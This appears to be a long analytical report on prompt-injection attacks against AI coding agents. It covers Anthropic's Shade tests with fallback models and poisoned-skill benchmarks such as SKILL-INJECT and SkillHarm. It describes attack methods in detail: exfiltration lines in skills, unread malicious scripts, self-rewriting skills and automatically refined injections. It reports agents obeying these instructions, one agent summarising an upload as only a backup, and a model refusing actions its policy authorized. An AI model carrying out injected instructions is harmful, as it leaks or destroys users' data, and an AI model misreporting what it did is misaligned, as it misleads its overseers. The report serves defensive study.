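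In the older Shade test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 that got a valid response, and failed on 9.77% of those it answered. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 itself and resisted every attack. Opus 4.8 also answered 99% of the requests in the Fable 5 test and 57% in the Opus 5 test. Only Sonnet 5 answered every request itself, so only its two rows in the table describe a single model.

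In the stronger test, about 64% of requests fell back to Opus 4.8, and every success came through it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly led to a successful attack. If *f* is the rate at which Opus 4.8 failed, then

0.64 × *f* + 0.36 × 0 ≈ 0.5687

so *f* is about 89%. The headline figure for Fable 5.1 is therefore an average of an older model that nearly always failed and a newer one that never did.

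Fable 5.1 had no failures in the 2,826 requests it answered, but these were not a random sample of attacks. The classifier had removed the requests that looked most like cyberattacks, and those may also have contained the most effective injections. If the sample had been random and the attempts independent, the true failure rate would be below about 0.11%, with 95% confidence.

The older test offers some evidence that this selection matters, because the fallback model, Opus 4.8, failed at quite different rates in the two tests. It failed on 9.77% of the requests passed on from Fable 5.1. In the Opus 5 test with thinking, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of requests, and the overall attack success rate was 2.68%. Even if every successful attack had come through Opus 4.8, it would have failed on only about 4.7% of the requests it received.

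Two other things could have made Fable 5.1 look more resistant than it is. Shade trained against earlier Claude models, so its attacks may work better on Opus 4.8 than on Fable 5.1, and an attacker trained on Fable 5.1 itself might do better. Also, if the classifier reads what the model starts to write, it could have passed the request to Opus 4.8 whenever Fable 5.1 began to follow a malicious instruction. The test would then have recorded the attack's success against Opus 4.8, the fallback.

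Still, the directly answered requests did not come only from scenarios that were easy to defend. The attacker succeeded through the fallback, Opus 4.8, in 38 of the 40 scenarios. The other two had at most 400 attempts, so if each request was one attempt, at least 2,426 of the 2,826 directly answered requests came from scenarios in which some attack worked on Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 is probably harder to attack than Opus 4.8, but this test doesn't measure by how much.

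Some attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in other settings. On the fixed benchmark, four attacks succeeded in the 5,471 runs it handled itself. One of the two successful attacks in computer use was also against Fable 5.1 directly. For browser use, Anthropic built 110 test environments with attacks developed against Opus 4.7, and gave the attacker ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, 21 against fallback models and eight against Fable 5.1. Fallback models handled about 16% of attempts, so attacks succeeded roughly 12% of the time against them and 0.9% of the time against Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded once Anthropic turned on auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

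Anthropic concludes from the fixed benchmark that fallbacks do not reduce robustness, because the failure rates were almost equal, at 0.06% for requests that fell back and 0.07% for the rest. But the two groups contained different mixes of tasks. About half of the coding runs fell back, but under 10% of the computer-use and tool-use runs did. The fallback therefore received mostly coding attacks, which rarely work on this benchmark, while Fable 5.1 received most of the computer-use attacks, which work more often.

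Unlike Fable 5.1, both Fable 5 and Opus 5 failed against the stronger attacker on requests they answered themselves, as well as through the fallback. Anthropic does not give the fallback share for Opus 5 in this test. If it was still 57% and Opus 4.8 failed every time, Opus 5 must have failed on about 79% of the requests it answered itself to reach the total of 90.93%. A smaller fallback share or fewer failures by Opus 4.8 would make that figure higher. Either Fable 5.1 is far more resistant than a model released about two months earlier, or its classifier kept the hardest attacks from reaching it, or both.

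The next Fable model may help to settle this. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 triggered about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1, and that blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.2 should therefore face many attacks that the classifier would previously have diverted. If Fable models are robust, attacks on its coding should succeed far less often. If the classifier had been removing the most dangerous attacks, some of those attacks will now succeed against Fable itself. Opus 5.5, in contrast, sends most cybersecurity tasks to Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), so its coding results may also combine the behavior of two models.

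### How the coding figures changed during 2026

In February 2026, VentureBeat reported from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that all 200 attempted injection attacks in a constrained coding environment had failed, even without any safeguards. In June, Anthropic described the model behind Fable 5 as broadly comparable to two other recent models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, in how well it resists attacks on agents, and reported the best result up to then on Gray Swan's benchmark. In September, attacks on Fable 5 in coding succeeded 9.70% of the time with the older attacker and 86.87% of the time with the stronger one.

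Three changes in the tests explain these numbers, and the stronger attacker had by far the largest effect. Anthropic published results for both attackers on the same models and scenarios, so its effect can be isolated. With thinking on, switching to the stronger attacker multiplied the success rate by about 6 for Fable 5.1, 9 for Fable 5, 34 for Opus 5 and 65 for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's rate rose from 0.3% to 19.47%, roughly as Nasr and colleagues would predict for a model that had looked nearly invulnerable. The February result doesn't show how Opus 4.6 would have done against the stronger attacker.

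Fallbacks are harder to separate out. Anthropic first included them in these coding results in September. With the older attacker, they account for all of the successes recorded against Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the Fable 5 requests, so the 9.70% is almost no evidence about Fable 5 itself. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 requests in that test and Fable 5 answered even fewer, which is too few to show that either model would have scored zero without fallbacks. With the stronger attacker, fallbacks explain most of the gap between the two models' scores, according to Anthropic.

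The third change corrected a labeling error. Gray Swan found that in earlier cards, runs of Claude 5 models labeled "without thinking" had used thinking, because the models' default setting had changed. The error can't have affected Opus 4.6, which belongs to an earlier generation, or the Fable results, which always use thinking. With the older attacker, the corrected results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 differ by less than one percentage point with and without thinking. With the stronger attacker, thinking lowered the attack success rate against Sonnet 5 from 40.30% to 19.47% but raised it against Opus 5 from 84.94% to 90.93%.

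The figures for computer use fell while those for coding rose. VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, with thinking on and no safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In September, Shade succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 2 of 14 computer-use scenarios, or about 14%.

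Browser results also improved. In July, Anthropic reported that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder covered the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Two months later, the stronger version of Shade succeeded in more than 90% of its attempts on Opus 5 in coding, before probes were applied. A model's result on one kind of task is a poor guide to its result on another.

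### Where the tests place the attack

In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic's example of prompt injection is an email with hidden text that tells the agent to forward a month of internal messages. The browser attacks are in screenshots and page text, and the probes are applied to tool results. The card doesn't mention skills or tool descriptions in its account of the injection tests. OpenAI also put the attacks in tool results when it tested GPT-5.2.

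A few of Gray Swan's coding scenarios could still involve a skill file, but outsiders can't check because Gray Swan withholds its benchmark items to keep them out of training data. Neither company reports a separate result for skills or tool descriptions, so the published percentages don't show whether a model that ignores a malicious instruction in an email would also ignore one in a skill.

According to iAfrica, Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, has warned that attackers now write long, code-like passages that models treat as genuine instructions. An attacker who poisons a skill has less need to disguise instructions this way.

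Some outside testers do look at skills. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, includes an analysis of skills and other entry points in office work such as evaluating a bond portfolio. PromptArmor also says no other known benchmark has successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan reports a 2.5% attack success rate for that model.

A test for skills also has to check whether the agent followed the skill's legitimate instructions. In most injection tests, a model can score perfectly by ignoring every instruction in the data. An agent that ignored every instruction in a skill file would resist the attack but fail to do what the user installed the skill for.

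## Malicious instructions inside skill files

In an October 2025 experiment, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko added one line to a presentation skill, which led Claude Code to upload the user's slides to an outside server. Claude Code's closing summary mentioned only a backup.

Claude Code normally asks before it runs a command, so the user had a chance to stop the upload. But each request includes an option to allow the action and not be asked again, and the researchers, acting as the user, chose it every time. Editing slides takes several Python commands, so the approval meant for those edits also covered the backup script, a closely related Python command with a different purpose.

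The attack worked whether the line was in the skill's description or in its body. It also worked without a separate script, although running a file with "backup" in its name looks less suspicious in the terminal than sending data to an unknown address. Claude's web interface blocked the upload because it allowed network connections only to package managers, the services that distribute software libraries. Schmotz and colleagues then changed the skill so that Claude's answer included a link with a password from the last slide hidden in its address. Opening the link would have sent the password to the attacker.

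These demonstrations did not measure how often the attack failed. The Claude Code version also depended on a user who hadn't read the skill closely and had given a standing approval.

### How the SKILL-INJECT benchmark works

Four months later, Schmotz and colleagues published *SKILL-INJECT* to measure how often such attacks succeed. It uses 23 skills for work such as editing documents, machine learning, payments and healthcare. It has 30 obvious injections, which an agent should never carry out, and 41 contextual injections, which would be legitimate in some settings and harmful in others. The obvious ones include instructions to delete all of a user's files, to encrypt them and send the key to the attacker, and to email a phishing link to every contact. The backup line is contextual because it would be a sensible rule at a company that owns the server. The team paired the injections with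 ordinary user requests to make 202 test cases, 76 obvious and 126 contextual.

Each test runs in an isolated container, where the agent receives the user's request and the poisoned skill. A separate language model then reads the agent's final answer, the working folder and a log of every shell command. It decides whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the injected instruction.

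The team tested the contextual injections under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no policy on the action. In the second, its standing instructions authorized the action, for instance by approving backups to the server named in the skill. In the third, they forbade it, for instance by stating that file transfers to unapproved destinations violate company rules.

The table shows how often each model carried out the injected instruction, in percent. Claude models ran in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex and Gemini models in Gemini CLI. The "five positions" column gives the share of obvious-injection scenarios in which the injected line succeeded at least once when the team tried it in five places in the same file.

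| Model | Obvious, one run | Obvious, five positions | Contextual, no policy | Contextual, authorized | Contextual, forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 8.6 | 12.2 | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9 | 19.4 | 26.6 | 1.4 | 7.2 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3 | 66.7 | 32.4 | 30.9 | 24.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3 | 38.9 | 30.2 | 21.6 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7 | 61.1 | 59.7 | 53.2 | 25.9 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3 | 75.0 | 57.6 | 74.8 | 45.3 |
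| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | – | – | 64.7 | 68.3 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7 | 63.9 | 46.0 | 68.3 | 42.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2 | 72.2 | 67.6 | 85.6 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 36.7 | 57.6 | 33.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | – | 37.4 | 58.3 | 41.0 |

The paper's text gives a range of 41% to 79% for contextual injections without a policy, but its detailed results range from 8.6% to 67.6%. The results also cover 82 obvious and 139 contextual cases, slightly more in total than the benchmark's stated size. Neither discrepancy changes the overall finding that the least resistant model carried out obvious injections eight times as often as the most resistant one.

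Models from the same developer also differed widely. OpenAI had trained both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex against prompt injection, but GPT-5.2-Codex carried out obvious injections in 42.7% of runs, compared with 18.3% for GPT-5.2.

Haiku 4.5 has the lowest rates in most columns, but it completed only 64.8% of the users' tasks when it had no policy, compared with 96.1% for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. A model that fails to follow a skill also fails to follow the malicious lines in it. The older GPT-4 had the lowest attack success rate of all the models and the lowest task completion, largely because many of the skill files were too long for its context window. *SkillHarm*, a later benchmark, attributes many apparent attack failures to agents that never engaged with the poisoned file. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 are therefore better evidence that a model can use a skill well and still resist some of an attacker's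 additions.

### Whether the agent is wrong to obey

Obeying the backup line is defensible. The user installed the skill so the agent would follow it, and many organizations require backups. The agent can't tell who owns the server. If it questioned every unfamiliar rule in a skill, it would be of little use, since skills exist to supply rules the model doesn't already know.

Schmotz and colleagues accept much of this argument. They call the cases without a policy ambiguous and warn that penalizing agents heavily for them could confuse security with excessive refusal. The "no policy" column therefore measures how readily agents follow plausible instructions from a stranger, and only some of those runs are clear mistakes.

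The argument is weaker for obvious injections, because no user wants their files deleted. But these injections are obvious in their effect, and their wording may not reveal it. In one of the printed examples, the skill asks the agent to run a script that supposedly checks the integrity of the files but actually deletes them. An agent can't know this without opening the script.

The forbidding policy addresses the argument more directly, because the agent can't use the skill to justify an action that the organization running the agent has prohibited. Under this policy, ten of the eleven models carried out the prohibited action less often, and GPT-5.2's rate dropped from 30.2% to 6.5%. But five models still carried it out in more than 40% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so slightly more often than without a policy.

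Some of these failures may reflect unclear prohibitions. In the backup example, the authorizing policy gives the server's exact address, but the forbidding policy mentions only "unapproved destinations", and the skill describes the server as the company's own. A model could therefore treat the server as an approved destination. Both policies also begin with the same sentence, that the actions described may seem ambiguous but are necessary. A prohibition that named the server would have tested the models better. Comparisons between developers are also less reliable because the team added the policy to the system prompt in Claude Code and Gemini CLI but to AGENTS.md in Codex.

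A low rate under the forbidding policy doesn't prove that the model applied the policy, since a model that refused everything would also score well. The authorized condition helps distinguish applying the policy from refusing everything. A model that followed the policy would act nearly always when authorized and almost never when forbidden, a difference close to 100 percentage points. The largest difference in the results was 29.5 points, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. GPT-5.2, whose rates were much lower, had a difference of 15.1 points.

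Opus 4.5 carried out 7.2% of forbidden actions but only 1.4% of authorized ones, the reverse of what the policies were meant to achieve. Its written reasoning treated the policy as part of the attack because the policy and the skill contained the same outside address. That suspicion was reasonable, since the researchers had written both, but an administrator with a real backup server would have had trouble getting Opus 4.5 to use it. Schmotz and colleagues tried several other wordings for the policy's opening and closing lines, and none reliably helped. Opus 4.5's resistance seems to have come mostly from general suspicion, which either kind of policy increased.

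### Changing the position, the description or the script

An attacker who publishes skills can try many versions. Trying the malicious line in five positions raised the share of obvious injections that worked at least once to 66.7% for Sonnet 4.5 and 38.9% for GPT-5.2. It made little difference for Opus 4.5 and none for Haiku 4.5. Changing the user's request without moving the line had no statistically significant effect.

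These gains are smaller than they would be if the attempts were independent. With a 15.9% chance of success per run, five independent attempts against Opus 4.5 would succeed at least once 58% of the time, but the observed figure is 19.4%. For Sonnet 4.5, independent attempts would succeed at least once 96% of the time, but the observed figure is 66.7%. The comparison is rough because the single-run figures come from a different selection of injections and a different judge. Still, it suggests that whether Opus 4.5 follows an injection depends little on where the injection appears in the file.

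When the team varied the skill and the user's task as well as the position, 83.3% of obvious injections succeeded in at least one of five runs against Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 19.4% against Haiku 4.5.

An attacker gains a further advantage by also controlling the skill's description, which loads before the user's request. Schmotz and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.2-Codex, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini by keeping the malicious line in the body and adding one malicious sentence to the description. The rate rose from 38.7% to 52.8%, averaged over the three models and all three policy conditions.

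The extra sentence was especially important when a policy forbade the action. Without the sentence, the policy reduced the average rate from 46.8% to 26.1%. Adding the sentence raised it to 43.7%, which reversed most of the reduction. The team attributes this to the description making the malicious action look like part of the skill's normal behavior before the model considers the warning.

Putting the harmful code in a separate script also helped the attacker. Contextual injections succeeded 71.8% of the time with a script and 53.8% with the instruction written directly in SKILL.md. For obvious injections, the figures were 62.8% and 53.7%. The models often ran the script without first checking what it did.

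### The same models as screeners

Schmotz and colleagues also showed seven models the text of a skill and its scripts, and asked them to answer yes or no on whether they would recommend using it. The models recommended between 88.2% and 98.5% of the clean skills. They recommended fewer of the skills with an injection, from 4.4% for Opus 4.5 to 35.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

When asked about safety, Sonnet 4.5 recommended only 10.3% of the poisoned skills. As an agent working on tasks such as spreadsheets and slides, it carried out 46.3% of obvious injections and 32.4% of contextual ones without a policy. The sets of cases differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too large to be explained by an inability to recognize malicious text.

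Newer screeners do better on planted injections. *SkillSecurer* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) reports that its scanner, running on Claude Sonnet 5, found all 345 injections in controlled tests.

The screeners in *SKILL-INJECT* were much worse at accepting skills when a policy authorized the injected action. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 still rejected all of these skills. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro each correctly recommended 63.2% of them, but had also let through more unauthorized injections than Opus 4.5. None of the seven models both had a high detection rate and tended to accept what the policy allowed.

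### How rarely agents recognize the attack

In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested a single kind of attack on a much larger scale. They took 471 Linux commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library of attack techniques that security teams use to test their systems. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description for every command, giving 2,826 poisoned skill files. Each file presented the command as a setup step required before any other work.

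The team then asked two agents to build a simple web app in a project containing one of the files. Gemini CLI used Gemini 3 Flash, and Qwen Code, an open-source agent from Alibaba, used Qwen3-Coder-Plus. Both could run any command without approval and had 120 seconds. Across 5,629 completed runs, the attack succeeded about 96% of the time against Gemini CLI and 72% to 74% against Qwen Code. The success rate against Gemini CLI was almost the same whichever model had written the description, and the rate against Qwen Code varied only modestly.

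Yang and colleagues counted a run as a success if the transcript showed that the agent had executed the command or intended to. A separate check confirmed execution in only one run. They attribute this to the time limit and the restricted test environment, which often cut the agent off after it had announced what it would do. Their figures therefore measure how often the agent decided to comply, not how often the command ran. *SKILL-INJECT* required evidence that the agent had carried out the instruction, which may partly explain why Gemini 3 Flash scored 62.2% on its obvious injections and about 96% in Yang and colleagues' tests.

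The user's request probably raised the figures as well. The user told the agent to look for available skills and then execute the necessary steps, so skipping a "required" step was arguably disobeying the user. Yang and colleagues consider the results a lower bound on the danger because their attack was simple, but whether they are depends on how often real users give such open instructions.

Reading thousands of transcripts by hand was impractical, so three small language models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B) judged each run by majority vote. A judge that reported a success had to quote the line that proved it. Because one judge had invented most of its supporting quotations in early trials, a program discarded the vote if the quotation did not appear in the transcript or contained only a refusal. Another rule then added runs in which the agent had clearly committed to running the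 command but two judges had missed it. The lower figure for each agent is the majority vote (95.5% and 71.6%), and the upper figure includes the added runs (96.1% and 74.0%).

The judges mostly agreed about Gemini CLI, with estimated success rates between 87.8% and 96.9%. For Qwen Code, Llama-3-8B marked 94.8% of runs as successful, Gemma-2-9B 72.3% and Mistral-7B 22.4%, and their agreement was no better than chance. Gemini CLI usually said it would run the command, while Qwen Code tended to mention the setup step and move on to the web app without clearly saying it would run it. In a study with a single judge, the figure for Qwen Code would have depended heavily on which judge was used.

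To check the vote, one researcher labeled 220 transcripts on which the judges had disagreed, without seeing their decisions. The labels matched the majority in 93.6% of cases. Extending them to all the disputed runs gave an estimate of 70.9% for Qwen Code, with a 95% confidence interval from 65.6% to 75.7%. The overall rates are therefore fairly solid, though they depend on one person's reading of the hardest transcripts.

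Of the 843 unsuccessful runs, only 112 (1.99% of all completed runs) contained an explicit refusal on safety grounds. In 421, the setup step never appeared in the transcript, and in 236 the agent mentioned it but neither ran nor refused it. In the other 74, Qwen Code declined the step because it seemed irrelevant to building a web app. Excluding the runs that never mentioned the step, the conditional attack success rate is approximately 98% for Gemini CLI and 85% for Qwen Code, so much of Qwen Code's apparent resistance was inattention.

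Some of Qwen Code's resistance was real caution, however. It followed only 38.5% of commands that would send data out of the system, compared with 87.2% of those meant to gain initial access. Gemini CLI's rate was at least 87.9% in every category. In one pair of runs with the same poisoned skill, Gemini CLI said it would run the command because the project guidelines required it. Qwen Code opened the script, noticed that it would read a system file listing user accounts, and built the web app without running the script.

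### Attacks refined against the agent

The injections in *SKILL-INJECT* were handwritten and not tuned to particular models. In *SkillJect*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that rewrites a poisoned skill when the agent ignores or refuses the malicious part. In Claude Code, the attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 47.0% of cases, GPT-5-mini in 83.8% and the Chinese model GLM-4.7 in 97.2%. A success means the agent ran the harmful script after some number of revisions, so these rates are closer to scenario-level success than to the chance that a single attempt works.

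On a smaller set of 30 skills, the attacker succeeded 28.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 29.2% against Claude Opus 4.6. The attacker succeeded between 74.3% and 95.8% of the time against four other recent models, all from Chinese developers. Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 injection attempts in Anthropic's constrained coding test in February, even without safeguards, but that result did not predict safety in the skill test. The two tests used different attacks and environments, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of using a skill.

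Crude attacks succeeded far less often. When Jia and colleagues wrote explicit malicious commands into SKILL.md, none of the ten models they tested carried them out. They also collected malicious skills from public sources, and the agents refused or ignored most of the instructions in them. Differences in wording could explain why success rates were higher elsewhere. In a comparison using the same skills and harmful scripts, the handwritten attacks from *SKILL-INJECT* succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in 26.7% of cases and the automatically refined ones in 48.9%.

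*Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents* (Fujinuma, Gangal and Rebedea, 2026) similarly found that rewording the malicious instructions in *SKILL-INJECT*, without changing their meaning, raised the attack success rate to as much as 81.4%.

An attacker doesn't necessarily need access to the model that the victim uses. Skills refined against GLM-4.7 worked unchanged on Sonnet 4.6 in 35.8% of cases, compared with 47.0% for skills refined against Sonnet 4.6 itself. Skills written for one user task also worked on others, though less often. When Jia and colleagues tried them on 20 other tasks with GLM-4.7, success fell from 95–98% to 70–80%, depending on the type of attack.

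An attack's success can depend heavily on the set of tasks. Mecca and colleagues summarize results for POISE, an attack that counts as successful only if the agent also completes the user's task correctly. Against GPT-5.2 in Codex, it succeeded 89% of the time on 25 tasks from *SKILL-INJECT*, but only 16% of the time on 27 tasks from another benchmark. GPT-5.2 had been among the more resistant models against handwritten attacks, but the 89% success rate suggests that this resistance depended partly on the attacker.

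Attackers can also split an attack between skills. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used two poisoned skills together in Claude Code, counting only cases where a single poisoned skill had failed. The combined attack succeeded in 44.4% of those cases against Sonnet 4.6, 51.2% against GLM-5.3-Flash and 76.2% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Testing skills one at a time therefore misses some of the risk to users who install many.

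### Tests of newer models

Most published success rates for poisoned skills are for models released before July 2026. Models have changed quickly since then, so it would be a mistake to apply the figures for Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash to their successors. Some recent open-weight models remain vulnerable in simpler settings. *Poisoned Skills* (Manjusha and Emani, 2026) reports an average success rate of 45% across seven of them when a corrupted skill file was used to make a question-answering agent answer forbidden questions.

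There is much less evidence for the newest Claude models. PromptArmor's *Anthropic’s Skill Scanner Defeated by Backdoored Skills* describes a demonstration in which Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 ran an attacker's code from a malicious skill and Opus 5 did not. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, and it tested one skill only a few times, which is too few to estimate a success rate for any of the models. *Trojan Horse* (2026) includes GPT-5.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 in a larger set of experiments, but its attacks are in code repositories, where an agent has less reason to follow a stranger's instructions than in a skill.

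## Scripts run unread and skills that change after installation

Most of the attacks described so far put a malicious line where the model would read it, so the model had a chance to reject it. Attackers can remove that chance by hiding the harmful code in a script, because agents normally run a skill's scripts without reading them. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), an analysis of the skill format, notes that the model acts on a script's output but cannot inspect what the script did. Attackers can also delay the harm, so that the skill looks clean at installation and causes damage only in a later session.

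### How SkillHarm tests both

*SkillHarm*, a benchmark from June 2026 that was updated in October, covers both possibilities with 879 attacks on 71 skills. In the fixed scenario (687 attacks), the skill contains the harmful content from the start, and any session that uses it can trigger the harm. In the self-changing scenario (192 attacks), one of the skill's scripts does its normal job, then rewrites another file in the skill's folder as it finishes. The user's first task ends without harm. When a later task uses the skill, the agent loads the rewritten version, and the team measures the attack's success only after this second task.

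The attacks aim to cause 12 kinds of harm. Some try to leak data, poison it or falsify the agent's output. Others try to gain extra privileges, change files without permission, install backdoors or malware, or damage or disable the system. The rest try to change the agent's goal, erase evidence, or use the agent as a proxy for other attacks.

Claude Code with Opus 4.7 designed the attacks. For the fixed scenario, the team chose files that agents had used in at least 30% of earlier, harmless runs of the same task. The team then tried each candidate attack on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A reviewing agent discarded those with a weak cover story or a technical fault, which left 70%. For every attack, a short program checks the state of the computer afterwards, for example whether a certain file exists, so the attack success rate doesn't depend on a language model's judgment.

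The table shows the results in percent. Conditional ASR covers only the runs in which the agent opened or ran the file with the payload. Refusals are the share of all runs in which the agent explicitly declined to do what the attacker wanted. A language model judged both from the transcripts. OpenCode is an open-source harness that works with models from many developers.

| Harness and model | ASR: fixed | ASR: self-changing | Conditional ASR: fixed | Conditional ASR: self-changing | Refusals: fixed | Refusals: self-changing |
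|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 51.6 | 62.6 | 70.2 | 25.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 27.4 | 9.4 | 41.3 | 41.5 | 37.8 | 14.1 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 86.3 | 69.3 | 90.7 | 77.4 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 81.4 | 65.6 | 85.6 | 72.7 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8 | 45.8 | 81.7 | 61.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| OpenCode, Qwen-3.6 27B | 53.9 | 51.6 | 68.4 | 65.0 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
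| OpenCode, GLM-5.2 | 52.0 | 42.4 | 62.9 | 58.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 48.8 | 32.8 | 62.0 | 58.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.4 in Codex was the most vulnerable combination in both scenarios, and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code was the least. Most of the models tested had already gone through safety training against prompt injection.

The rates in the table describe an attacker who discards weak attempts, as real attackers can. In a side experiment, the team had the same designer write new attacks for a random 30% of the fixed cases. The new attacks succeeded 61.8% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 33.2% against Sonnet 4.6, compared with 86.3% and 52.4% in the table. If the side experiment kept weak attempts, that would roughly explain the difference, since 70% of 86.3% is about 60%.

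### Reading a low score

Opus 4.7's 27.4% could mean that the model recognized most attacks or that it never came across them. The conditional rate helps to separate these explanations. If an attack can succeed only when the agent engages with the poisoned file, then

ASR = engagement rate × conditional ASR

For Opus 4.7 in the fixed scenario, 0.274 = *e* × 0.413, so the engagement rate *e* is about 0.66. In the other third of runs, the agent neither opened nor ran the payload file. Those runs count as failed attacks, but they are poor evidence that the model can resist an attack.

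GPT-5.4 in Codex engaged in about 95% of fixed runs. If Opus 4.7 had engaged that often and resisted as well as it actually did, attacks would have succeeded about 39% of the time, still less than half of GPT-5.4's rate. Most of Opus 4.7's advantage in this scenario therefore came from what it did after encountering the payload.

The 9.4% in the self-changing scenario is much less reassuring because Opus 4.7 engaged in less than a quarter of those runs, while GPT-5.4 engaged in about 90%. At GPT-5.4's engagement rate, Opus 4.7's score would have been about 37%. Among the runs where Opus 4.7 engaged, its rate was almost the same as in the fixed scenario, though this estimate is imprecise because it covers only about 40 runs.

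Moving Opus 4.7 to another harness produced nearly that result. In OpenCode, it engaged in about three quarters of the self-changing runs, and attacks succeeded in 39.5% of all those runs. The team concludes that Claude Code is a more secure harness and that Codex makes GPT-5.4 more vulnerable, since attacks on that model succeeded in 69.3% of runs in Codex and 50.0% in OpenCode. But Claude Code's advantage seems to come mainly from the agent not using the changed file, and it could disappear on a task that requires the file.

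Conditional ASR has a flaw too, since it may make careful models look weaker than they are. In some attacks, SKILL.md only points to a second file that holds the payload, and the judge bases its engagement label on that second file. An agent that distrusts the pointer and stops there counts as not having engaged. This probably happened with Opus 4.7 in OpenCode, where the fixed-scenario figures imply engagement in about 87% of runs, but successes and refusals add up to 92.5%. Either some refusals came before the agent reached the payload, or some runs contained both a refusal and a successful attack. The agent was therefore likely being cautious in some of the runs labeled as not engaged.

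### Malicious prose and malicious scripts

*SkillHarm* argues that current safety training leaves a gap. Agents trained against prompt injection may recognize a malicious instruction in a document such as SKILL.md but still run a script with the same aim. In the transcripts, agents often trusted a skill's helper scripts and ran them without reading them.

The benchmark's breakdown of the fixed scenario mostly supports this. The first two columns of figures below give the success rates, in percent, for all attacks that start from a document and all that start from a script already in the skill. The last two give the rates for two kinds of document attack, a harmful instruction written in the text and an instruction to run a new, harmful script.

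| Model | All document attacks | All script attacks | Document: written out | Document: run a new script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 46.9 | 88.0 | 43.0 | 70.8 |
| Opus 4.7 | 20.8 | 69.6 | 19.2 | 46.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.7 | 70.7 | 89.4 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.9 | 71.7 | 80.1 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 59.7 | 78.3 | 63.6 | 76.2 |
| Qwen-3.6 27B | 51.9 | 66.3 | 62.3 | 69.6 |

Script attacks worked better against the Claude, Gemini and Qwen models, but worse against both GPT models in Codex. The GPT models rarely refused anything, so the attacker gained little by hiding the harm. A payload in an existing script also fails whenever the agent does the task without that script. These two factors may explain the difference, though the team doesn't test this.

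The comparison within documents is cleaner because both attacks begin with text that the agent reads. Moving the harm into a new script raised the success rate for all six models, most for the two Claude models. The extra step alone doesn't explain the increase, since only 6.7% of attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded when the document sent it to a new text file instead. *SKILL-INJECT* also found that scripts helped the attacker.

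Opus 4.7's overall score is low partly because there were far more document attacks than script attacks, about 595 to 92 judging from the percentages. If the two kinds had equal weight, Opus 4.7's score would rise from 27.4% to about 45%, and GPT-5.4's would fall from 86.3% to about 80%.

These results don't prove that training is responsible, because the team did not compare trained and untrained versions of the same model. A model can't object to code it hasn't read, whatever its training. Better training could still help by teaching agents to open scripts before running them.

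Some newer models appear to handle scripts better, at least outside skills. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 recent models finance, consulting and legal tasks in shared workspaces with hundreds of files. In some cases, the attacker had replaced a helper script that the user asked the agent to run. These attacks succeeded 81% to 84% of the time on average, and attacks using a general-purpose script supplied by the attacker succeeded 73% of the time. But across all kinds of attack, the success rate was only 8% against Opus 5 and 20% against Sonnet 5.

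These script attacks make up 60 of the benchmark's 180 cases. Even if every successful attack on Opus 5 was a script attack, at most a quarter of the 60 succeeded. Opus 5 was therefore far more resistant to them than the average model, even though the user had asked it to run the script. A user's request gives an agent a stronger reason to run a script than a skill's instructions do.

### Malicious code in a skill's examples

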